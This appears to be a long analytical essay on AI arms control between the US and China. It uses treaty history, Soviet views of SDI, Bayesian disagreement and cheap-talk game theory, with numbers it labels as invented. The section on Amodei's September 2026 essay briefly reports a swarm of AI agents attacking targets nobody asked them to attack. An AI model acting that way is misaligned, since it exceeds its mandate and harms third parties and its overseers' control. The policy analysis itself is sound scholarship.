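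The two camps also disagreed about what a cheater would gain. Edward Teller, a physicist known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, and others argued that a state could learn a great deal from small secret tests, including how to build better battlefield weapons. Supporters of a ban thought such improvements would matter little when both sides already had large arsenals. Some supporters also saw the ban as a way to preserve the American lead in warhead design, and Eisenhower's science advisers judged in 1958 that a halt to testing would on balance favour the United States. In this case, supporters who wanted to freeze that lead had reason to play down the value of secret tests, while opponents of a treaty had reason to exaggerate it.

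By early 1963 the most visible disagreement was over how many on-site inspections to allow. The United States had once asked for about twenty a year on Soviet territory but had come down to seven, and Khrushchev offered three. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell a test from an earthquake, but, as Daley notes, they also gave the other side a chance to spy. He says that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

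A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections might have mattered. Suppose that 30 unexplained tremors a year could be explosions and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose where to go at random and always recognize a test site, three inspections have a 43% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 76% chance. Whether 43% is enough depends on how much a cheater would gain from five small tests, which the two camps disagreed about.

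The governments never settled on a number. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that it "banned only what could be seen". The superpowers went on testing underground for almost three decades, and building a shared technical basis for a complete ban took joint seismic work from the 1970s onwards.

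The test ban is only a partial precedent for overstating p, because the alleged exaggeration concerned the ease of evasion as well as the stakes. Exaggerating the stakes raises the detection probability that a treaty has to achieve, while exaggerating the ease of evasion lowers the detection probability that people think a given set of inspections will achieve. Either could be enough to prevent a treaty, so someone who wants to stop an AI agreement can exaggerate how easy it is to hide data centres without misrepresenting their beliefs about takeoff. It's also hard to show that anyone in the test ban debate said something he didn't believe. Teller may have believed everything he said, and someone who distrusts the Soviet Union will naturally find pessimistic assumptions about Soviet digging more plausible.

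### Why a sincere demand can also look like spying

Khrushchev's suspicion of inspectors is an instance of a general problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in their work on why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses the adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies the inspector without endangering the host. If a frightened state needs a detection probability of at least 0.80, and its rival can't provide more than 0.70 without exposing too many secrets, they can't reach a deal, even if both want one and neither is lying.

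The problem is worst when a state can't learn enough from outside a facility, and when banned and permitted activities take place in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biology. A missile silo is large, fixed and has one purpose, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

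Large AI data centres fall in between. Their size and power use make them fairly easy to find, but a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit, inspectors might have to examine the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and the training work itself. Daley argues that even summary data may reveal something, since a series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs its experiments. The host also has to worry about what its rival could extract from the stored reports with better AI in a few years.

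A demand for access is therefore weak evidence of fear. Suppose that the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the state across the table is truly frightened (p = 0.5) and a 70% chance that it isn't (p = 0.05). A frightened state always demands 0.80. An unfrightened one demands it half the time, for the sake of the intelligence. When the demand arrives, the chance that it is sincere is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

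So the rival should think the fear is slightly more likely than not to be a pretext. It will suspect a sincere state as much as a lying one, and sounding more alarmed won't help the sincere state much, because a liar could do that too.

### Beijing and the slowdown proposals of September 2026

The closest AI parallel to this dispute began with a company rather than a government. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. It proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments, while recognizing that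 compliance is hard to verify. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported him.

According to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, a report from Taiwan, Amodei also warns in the essay that if democracies held back their own AI and China then broke its side of the arrangement, AI might be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance. In the terms used here, that claim about how decisive cheating would be implies a fairly high p. In the meantime, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could happen without sacrificing "the United States’ lead in AI".

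Beijing objected two days later. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, as translated in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, in the state-run Global Times, has "spreading threat narratives" instead of "fearmongering". This is closer to the Chinese text reported by Wu and Cao (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. A Global Times editorial went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. UDN reports that the editorial accepted that AI brings real safety risks, including loss of control, but argued that the proposed slowdown was actually meant to protect an American monopoly.

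Other officials made similar complaints that week. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Commerce Ministry, answering a separate American accusation about copied models, said that the United States was pursuing a monopoly. But the article also reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political security. His warning seems similar to the American threat narratives that Guo criticized.

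These statements criticize the purpose of the warning, and none accuses Amodei or the American government of privately thinking that AI is less decisive than they say. Beijing didn't have to guess at that purpose, because Anthropic had already published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes better verification technology alongside a longer American lead, partly to increase American leverage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans so closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead. If a government adopted these proposals, Beijing would be right to say that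 they preserve an American advantage, but that wouldn't show that anyone had exaggerated the danger to get it.

The combination is hard to sell either way. In the ABC News report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

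Critics outside China doubted both the claim and the motive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a marginal advantage in AI models turns into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down, though Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine. Commercial advantage doesn't fully explain the proposal, since a company that only wanted freedom from regulation would be unlikely to invite evaluators in and ask governments to require the same of its competitors.

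The American government rejected the slowdown. Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that whoever wins AI wins, a claim he repeated in November. Someone who believes the stakes are enormous can therefore favor either a slowdown with chip controls or no slowdown, so it is difficult to infer a motive from the belief.

### What overstatement costs

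A state that believes AI is decisive has more reason to cheat, so a state that exaggerates this belief invites stricter inspections of itself. In the opening example, a detection probability of 0.37 would be enough to deter the state, but a rival that believes its claim will ask for 0.83. The state then has to open its laboratories to inspections it could have avoided. If it is ahead in AI, it may well lose more secrets than it gains.

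The exaggeration can also persuade the rival that AI is decisive. Suppose the rival starts with p = 0.05 and faces the inspections that the state demanded, with a detection probability of 0.80. A covert program is worth 5.95 to it if it escapes detection, so its expected result from cheating is

0.20 × 5.95 − 0.80 × 10 ≈ −6.8,

and it behaves. If the state's speeches raise the rival's p to 0.5, an undetected program is worth 50.5, and the result becomes

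0.20 × 50.5 − 0.80 × 10 ≈ +2.1.

The rival now has reason to cheat under the very inspections that the exaggeration was meant to secure.

Without an agreement, the same speeches could push the rival to race openly. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it could make dialogue harder and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a related complaint, that an earlier essay by Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and set off an arms race.

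The New Indian Express applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to American rhetoric. In the model, two players decide whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The newspaper interprets Trump's remark about winning, and Scott Bessent's that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for a rational agreement. The model also suggests that a laggard stops racing when its fear of catastrophe grows, not when its supply of chips falls. If that's right, a leader that wants its rival to stop would do better to emphasize that nobody can control the technology than that the winner takes everything.

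Exaggerating how decisive AI is can lead a rival to walk out of the talks or start to race, which mainly hurts a government that wants an agreement. Treaty opponents won't mind either outcome, and a laboratory may get funding or lighter regulation regardless. Exaggeration is therefore more likely to come from treaty opponents and domestic lobbies than from negotiators, unless the negotiators expect to learn a lot from the inspections and reveal very little.

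## The case that the differences are sincere, and the dispute over China

Governments may disagree about how decisive AI will be simply because nobody knows. Experts disagree about the technology too, even when they have no inspections to avoid or concessions to win. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 2017 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how long it would be before a machine could do mathematical research by itself. The researchers' forecasts are badly out of date now, but they varied widely, from about 15 years to almost 85, with an average of about 45.

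Different parts of a government may also disagree with each other. The calculations so far have given each state a single p, its probability that a covert lead would be decisive, but p may vary among a state's ministries, armed forces and companies, from 0.5 in one institution to 0.05 in another. A delegation can honestly report the view of the ministry that sent it while a laboratory in the same country works on the opposite assumption. If this is common, the motives for lying are real but explain little of the difference between what governments say.

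### Why honest governments might not agree

A *prior* is the probability that someone assigns to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. Suppose one government's prior that a covert lead would be decisive is 0.5, and another's is 0.05. Both see a published test result that is three times as likely if such a lead would be decisive as if it wouldn't. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises the first government's probability to 0.75 and the second's to 0.14. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 0.45 to 0.61. The second government would need to see three such results in all before it thought a decisive lead more likely than not.

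Smith and Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) models two nations with different priors about which of them would eventually win a war. This disagreement is one of the basic causes of fighting in the model. Because their priors differ, each side can know exactly what the other thinks and still think the other is wrong.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that attributing war to differing priors explains too little, much like saying that nations fight because they like to. They prefer to assume that everyone starts from the same prior and that later differences come from information, including education, advisers and life experience. They use small examples to show that people can still disagree a great deal under this assumption.

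One of their examples also works for AI. Suppose both governments begin with six equally likely scenarios, and a covert lead would be decisive in scenarios 1 and 2. Private information narrows the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6 for Washington and to 2, 3 and 5 for Beijing. Each government has three scenarios left, one of them decisive, so both put the probability p that a covert lead would be decisive at 1/3. Then a public test result rules out scenario 3. Washington had already ruled it out, so its p stays at 1/3, while Beijing's rises to 1/2. The same news has made two honest governments disagree, although they began with the same prior.

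Whether we assume that governments share a prior matters once they exchange estimates. If they do share one, and each side's estimate is common knowledge (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), rational governments must agree. On hearing that Beijing put the probability at 1/2, Washington would consider what evidence Beijing had and revise its own estimate. A disagreement that survived years of frank talks would therefore be suspicious if the governments shared a prior, but normal if their priors differed.

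Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defended their approach as useful for studying how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their differences during a war. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, then proved that in a broad class of models two sides can't go to war merely because both are optimistic. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* accepts the mathematics but argues that the proof needs two implausible assumptions, and that relaxing either makes such wars possible.

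Governments seem to have different priors about AI takeoff, since none has lived through one and learned what to expect. In practice it may not matter much who is right. A government has reason to revise its estimate after hearing another's only if it believes what it hears, and governments negotiating arms control often don't. Two governments that share a prior but distrust each other will therefore go on disagreeing, much as two governments with different priors would.

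Governments may also be at different stages of getting used to the technology. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a technology. During the early hype, people trust it more than they should. After some disappointments there can be a trust gap, when people still distrust the technology because of its past failures even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations become roughly accurate. His example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

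Horowitz writes about particular military uses of AI, expressly not about AGI, and he notes that some technologies skip the hype stage, so it's a stretch to apply his stages to takeoff. If they do apply, a government at the hype stage and a government in a trust gap would sincerely report very different values of p. Both values would be wrong, and each government would have grounds to think the other foolish.

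### Moscow's several opinions of Star Wars

The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is a well-documented example of a government divided over a rival's technology. Ronald Reagan proposed the program, better known as Star Wars, in March 1983 to stop Soviet missiles with lasers and other advanced weapons, some of them based in space. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs Soviet officials' views of the program, mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

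In public, Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Opinion inside the government was mixed. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry was enthusiastic about the American program because it could use the program to argue for similar projects of its own. In July 1985 the leadership approved the industry's plan for a large matching effort, despite the sceptical reports. Few of the projects were new. The package included the Mir space station, and Podvig thinks the industry probably bundled such projects to get more reliable funding.

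Parts of the Soviet government disagreed about whether SDI would work. An American analyst who learned of the July 1985 decision could reasonably have concluded that Moscow expected the program to work, while one who had seen only Velikhov's report would have concluded the opposite.

The balance inside the government also shifted. The industry's showpiece was Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for a future laser weapon. It became an embarrassment after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev pressed Reagan to limit missile defence in space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that most resembled weapons tests. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, approved the launch at the last moment that May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a diplomatic setback.

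Soviet demands for limits on SDI also reflected more than fear. Podvig argues that the leadership wanted limits partly because it couldn't otherwise resist pressure from its own industry to build a Soviet version. By the summer of 1987, the military and the industry had worked out relatively cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, missiles that burned out faster and weapons against satellites. That gave the leadership enough confidence to stop insisting on the limits, and it signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles that year.

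Podvig relies heavily on one official's papers, and SDI raised a narrower question than takeoff does: whether a particular defence could be built. Still, the Soviet Union created a large program to match SDI and loudly demanded restrictions on it, even though its own experts expected SDI to achieve little for many years.

### Three readings of Geneva

The Geneva talks of May 2024 raise the same difficulty, and there is no archive to consult. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had authorized the talks after meeting in Woodside, California, the year before. According to the Los Angeles Times, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Chinese officials reportedly dismissed runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls.

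The Chinese officials may not have believed in the danger. Jake Sullivan says they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is near and will transform the world. He thinks losing control of an AI system therefore seemed abstract to them, and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through the Chinese economy. Their doubts need not have come from ignorance. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) explains that Chinese scholars follow the American debate closely, and that a centre at Fudan University published its own Chinese version of a RAND report on AGI strategy.

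They may have been concealing a belief that they held, which would fit Daniel Remler's doubts about Beijing's professed lack of interest in AGI.

Or they may have suspected a trap, which Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see in any American initiative to restrict a capability. An official who thinks this way doesn't need an opinion about takeoff, because he distrusts the argument based on who is making it. Sullivan evidently believes that both disbelief and suspicion played a part, and an official could easily have felt both.

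Six months later, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Beijing therefore can't have regarded every American proposal on AI as a trap. But the agreement restricted only one use of AI and left both sides free to build whatever they liked, so it is weak evidence about p.

More recent evidence comes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that loss of control was still largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Contacts close to the regulators used "safety" to mean mainly security and the control of information. Chinese contacts also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that if Washington really cared about safety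 it would supply more computing power, since laboratories short of it test less thoroughly.

These conversations support both disbelief and suspicion. They are weaker evidence against concealment, because nobody would reveal a secret program to foreign visitors at a conference. They also may not reflect the views of Xi, whose opening speech discussed safety in terms that a leading AI safety researcher joked "could have been written by me".

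### What Beijing writes, funds and buys

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a commitment to explore pathways toward 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI. When the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the People's Daily soon explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task instead of one. The Skeptic makes this point in a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 on whether China was racing to AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that the term can no longer be translated as general-purpose AI, since the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. But Qian points out that AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

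The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case that Beijing takes AGI seriously. It traces the idea from a 2017 national AI plan, through Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2018 and April 2025, to local programs in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai. Some of this depends on generous interpretation. Xi didn't use the term AGI in 2018, and Jamestown infers the ambition from his call for scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones. In 2025 he told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Jamestown translates once as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and once as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Only the first translation includes the word "decisive", so an argument about decisiveness shouldn't rest on that wording.

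Specialists are just as divided about "AI Plus", the policy of putting AI into every part of the economy, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. Jamestown reads the policy's targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 as making applied AGI a benchmark of national modernization. ChinaTalk's Skeptic jokes that the name means AI plus anything except AGI. Kyle Chan leans toward the Skeptic's side in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, arguing that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and cars, and that with a few exceptions they talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks this contrast is false, because it finds that China is both spreading AI through its economy and funding several routes to AGI.

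China's lower spending on AI seems to favor the doubters, but it is poor evidence of disbelief because the country couldn't have spent much more. Brookings counts $650 billion in AI spending that four American companies had announced for 2026. Alibaba's early 2025 plan, then the largest such investment by a private Chinese company, was for about $52 billion over three years. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that when the Chinese industry ministry funded AGI projects, it listed them beside the metaverse and had in mind data centres of 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. But Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that China's leading AI companies are short of money as well as chips, and compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for the leading Chinese companies that had gone public.

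Chip purchases are harder to reconcile with the view that Beijing expects AI to give it a decisive lead within a few years. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government expecting such a lead would probably take every good chip it could get, while one that expected a long contest, or feared that Washington would soon cut it off again, might sensibly put its own industry first. Chinese laboratories seem to be in more of a hurry than the government. According to Graylin and colleagues, they train their best models largely on newer Nvidia hardware that they reach through partners abroad.

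Several leaders of Chinese laboratories talk as if they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's Wu Yongming calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Robin Li of Baidu says that today's best systems are far from AGI, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei thinks China should concentrate on practical problems. Company heads have a financial interest in how investors see their firms, so none of these statements is necessarily candid. In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally defined AGI as being "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one of several long-term goals.

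State-backed research looks more ambitious than the official language around it. The Beijing city government and the science ministry have backed an institute for general AI since 2020. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training, and claimed the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company with a reputation for focusing only on products, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian considers both organizations' work an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, although neither used the term.

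Qian doesn't think this is concealment, though it sounds like it. Automating software work is useful whatever one expects from AGI, and Chinese researchers have a reason to describe it in Beijing's vocabulary but no particular reason to use Silicon Valley's. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, much as Soviet designers presented old projects as an answer to SDI.

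Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, surprised people who thought China wasn't focused on frontier AI, and The Wire China now calls that view a misconception. But strong models show what laboratories can do, and companies build them to make money as well as to win a race.

Most of this argument is about whether Beijing believes in AGI, which is separate from whether it thinks a covert lead would be decisive. Many leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to require a system that acts in the physical world through robots, learns from the results and improves itself. Qian says this would take much longer than the software-driven takeoff that American companies expect. Such a program might need robots in factories and streets, and would be hard to hide. A Chinese official could therefore expect AGI, fund it generously and still sincerely put p close to zero.

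The theory is also convenient. Qian suggests that a country short of chips has strong incentives to favor a theory of AGI in which chips don't decide the outcome and manufacturing helps. The United States has more chips and fewer factories, and its companies favor a theory in which software and computing power decide the outcome. People can come to believe what suits them without lying, and a negotiator who holds such a belief will defend it sincerely.

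Few of these observations separate disbelief, concealment and suspicion of a trap:

| Observation | Beijing doubts AI will be decisive | Beijing hides a belief that it will be | Beijing mainly suspects a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing runaway AI in Geneva | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Naming AGI in the Five-Year Plan | Fits, as one research goal among many | Fits poorly, since the plan is public | Little bearing |
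| Modest spending | Fits | Fits, if money and chips are scarce | Little bearing |
| Limiting H200 imports | Fits | Fits poorly, unless it expects a long race | Fits, as fear of dependence |
| State-backed work on self-improving systems | Fits, since it is useful anyway | Fits | Little bearing |

On balance, the evidence suggests that China is divided over AGI rather than united behind a concealed plan. ChinaTalk judged in early 2025 that its Skeptic had the better case about government policy, but that some company founders sincerely aspired to build AGI. Beijing's interest has clearly grown since then, but the laboratories and the government still don't always seem to be coordinated. In July 2026, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no official pressure to stop publishing their models. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities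 were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories may not have known about the plan, that officials may have disagreed with one another, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower than it sounded.

### Washington under the same test

A Chinese analyst who tracked "super intelligence" through American documents, as Jamestown tracks 通用人工智能 through Chinese ones, would wrongly conclude that Washington's beliefs about AI had suddenly changed in 2026. The administration adopted the phrase because Donald Trump dislikes the word "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Xi agreed to use the phrase too, though it doesn't appear in Beijing's own text.

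Export controls are better evidence of concern, but they don't identify its cause. A government would restrict chips if it thought an AI lead would be decisive, but also if it was worried about ordinary military and commercial competition. American policy has also been inconsistent. Relaxing the controls on H200 sales is hard to reconcile with a high p, and Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026. This record probably doesn't reflect a single steady belief, and could easily have come from officials who disagreed with one another.

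Resistance to limits is similarly ambiguous, because people can oppose them whether they think AI will decide everything or see it as one more industry that regulators should leave alone. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. But Sullivan remembers the incoming Trump team as laissez-faire and not very interested in continuing the dialogue.

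The American position then changed as new evidence appeared. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over it in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. American officials probably changed their minds, since it would be odd for a government to feign indifference for more than a year and then stop as soon as something frightening appeared. The Chinese side apparently took the same model seriously, which suggests that its disbelief in Geneva, if it was disbelief, was about runaway AI and not AI in general.

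American spending is also weaker evidence of what the US government believes than it seems. The $650 billion comes from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so it reflects what their executives and shareholders expect, and they may expect large profits without expecting anyone to dominate the world.

### What it costs to mistake sincerity for deceit

Suppose, with the same invented inputs as before, that Washington holds p = 0.5 and Beijing says it holds 0.05. As before, a detection probability of 0.37 deters an honest Beijing, while one that secretly holds 0.5 takes 0.83. Suppose also that Beijing can't allow more than 0.70. At 0.70 an honest Beijing will comply and a lying one will cheat. Washington's expected loss is then

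0.30 × 0.5 × 100 = 15

multiplied by the probability that Beijing is lying. Washington tolerates a loss of 2, so it can sign if it puts the chance of a lie at 13% or less. If it puts the chance at 20% it will refuse. Should Beijing have been honest all along, suspicion will have cost both of them an agreement that would have held. (This leaves out what Beijing would want from inspections of the United States.)

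Washington also can't solve the problem by giving Beijing the benefit of the doubt. If it signs and Beijing is lying, the expected loss is the full 15, more than seven times what Washington tolerates.

Misjudging why Chinese officials disagree also leads to the wrong remedy. Better evidence might persuade officials who sincerely doubt that AI will be decisive, as Mythos seems to have done for cyberattacks. It will do much less to persuade officials who suspect a trap, particularly if it comes from American laboratories. Those officials might respond to a concession. The request that Graylin and colleagues heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Inspectors become the main answer only if Beijing is hiding something.

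Treating an honest government as a liar can also strengthen the people inside it who want to race. Podvig concludes that SDI mostly emboldened the Soviet officials who saw security as confrontation, while the arms talks gave the leadership an alternative to the industry's plans. Some Chinese scientists want more money for AGI, but according to Qian, their government is still mainly interested in other things. If the American government keeps insisting that China must be racing in secret, it gives those scientists a good argument for more funding.

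## How much a bare statement of belief can convey

Washington would have no reason to turn down an honest Beijing if Beijing could say what it thought and Washington could believe it. A government could announce its p. Game theorists call such an announcement *cheap talk*, a statement that can be made freely and binds nobody, and they have worked out fairly precisely when a listener can learn from it. Their results are general theory that nobody has tested on AI negotiations, and the numbers below are again invented.

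### Why states don't just tell each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars are expensive, so both sides would do better to agree on a war's result without fighting it. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. But they can't both be right, and they could discover this by comparing what they know. Ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain the war, because something must also stop them from sharing information.

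His answer is that states want a good deal as well as peace, so a state that would give way has a reason to sound as if it would fight. In his model, one state decides how much to take and the other decides whether to go to war over it. Letting the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for makes no difference. If the first state took less after a tough announcement, the second state would make one whether or not it would fight, and the first state would learn nothing from it.

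On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's secretary of state, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". According to Fearon, such warnings had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff.

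Japan's position before its 1904 war with Russia is closer to the AI case. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent a Japanese victory. A government with an alarming unreleased model would have the same difficulty, because its rival could dismiss a bare claim as bluster but might learn from proof how to build the model.

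Fearon's result depends on every kind of state wanting the same response. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the general rule that cheap talk can inform a listener only if different types of speaker want different responses from the listener (a speaker's type is its hidden characteristic, here its p). The simple calculations about inspections do not meet this condition. Whatever its p, a state that might cheat wants inspectors to be less likely to catch it, and a state that fears cheating wants them to be more likely to catch its rival. If states cared about nothing else, their statements about takeoff would convey nothing about their beliefs.

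A treaty can change what states want. If one standard applies to both sides, a state can get strict inspections of its rival only by accepting strict inspections at home, with the delays and lost secrets they bring. A state that thinks a covert lead would achieve little will not find this worthwhile, while a state that fears such a lead may accept it. States with different beliefs then want different standards, so what they say about their beliefs may be informative.

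### Crawford and Sobel's model

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much a speaker can convey when its interests partly match the listener's. A simple version of their model fits a negotiation over inspections.

The speaker knows its own p. The listener doesn't, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The speaker makes a statement, and the listener then sets the detection standard, d. For simplicity, d is scaled so that the listener's ideal standard equals p. The speaker would prefer a standard higher by b, perhaps because it wants the intelligence that inspections provide. Both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the standard and its own ideal.

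The speaker can't credibly announce an exact number. Suppose b is 0.1 and the listener takes numbers at face value. A speaker with p = 0.3 wants a standard of 0.4, so it says 0.4. If the listener expects this and subtracts 0.1, the speaker will say 0.5, and so on, so no amount of exaggeration is stable.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the speaker says only that a decisive lead is "unlikely" or that it is "a real possibility", and the listener takes the first to mean p is below 0.3 and the second to mean p is above it. The listener responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after the first statement and 0.65 after the second. A speaker with p = 0.3 wants a standard of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no preference between them. A speaker with a lower p does better with 0.15, and a speaker with a higher p does better with 0.65, so each tells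 the truth. The speaker would still like to exaggerate slightly, but the only lie available would move the listener's response too far to benefit the speaker.

The same reasoning gives the cut-points for any b. Take three neighbouring cut-points x, y and z, in ascending order. A speaker with p = y wants y + b, and this has to lie halfway between the middles of the two ranges:

y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4, so (z − y) = (y − x) + 4b.

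Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2, so at most three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. At b = 0.25, the difference is 1, which is the length of the whole scale, so only one range fits.

| How much stricter the speaker wants the standard (b) | Messages that survive | Cut-points | Standards the listener sets | Listener's typical error about p |
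|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact numbers | None needed | Equal to p | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing conveyed | None | 0.50 | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the root mean square. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, but the theorem itself is correct.)

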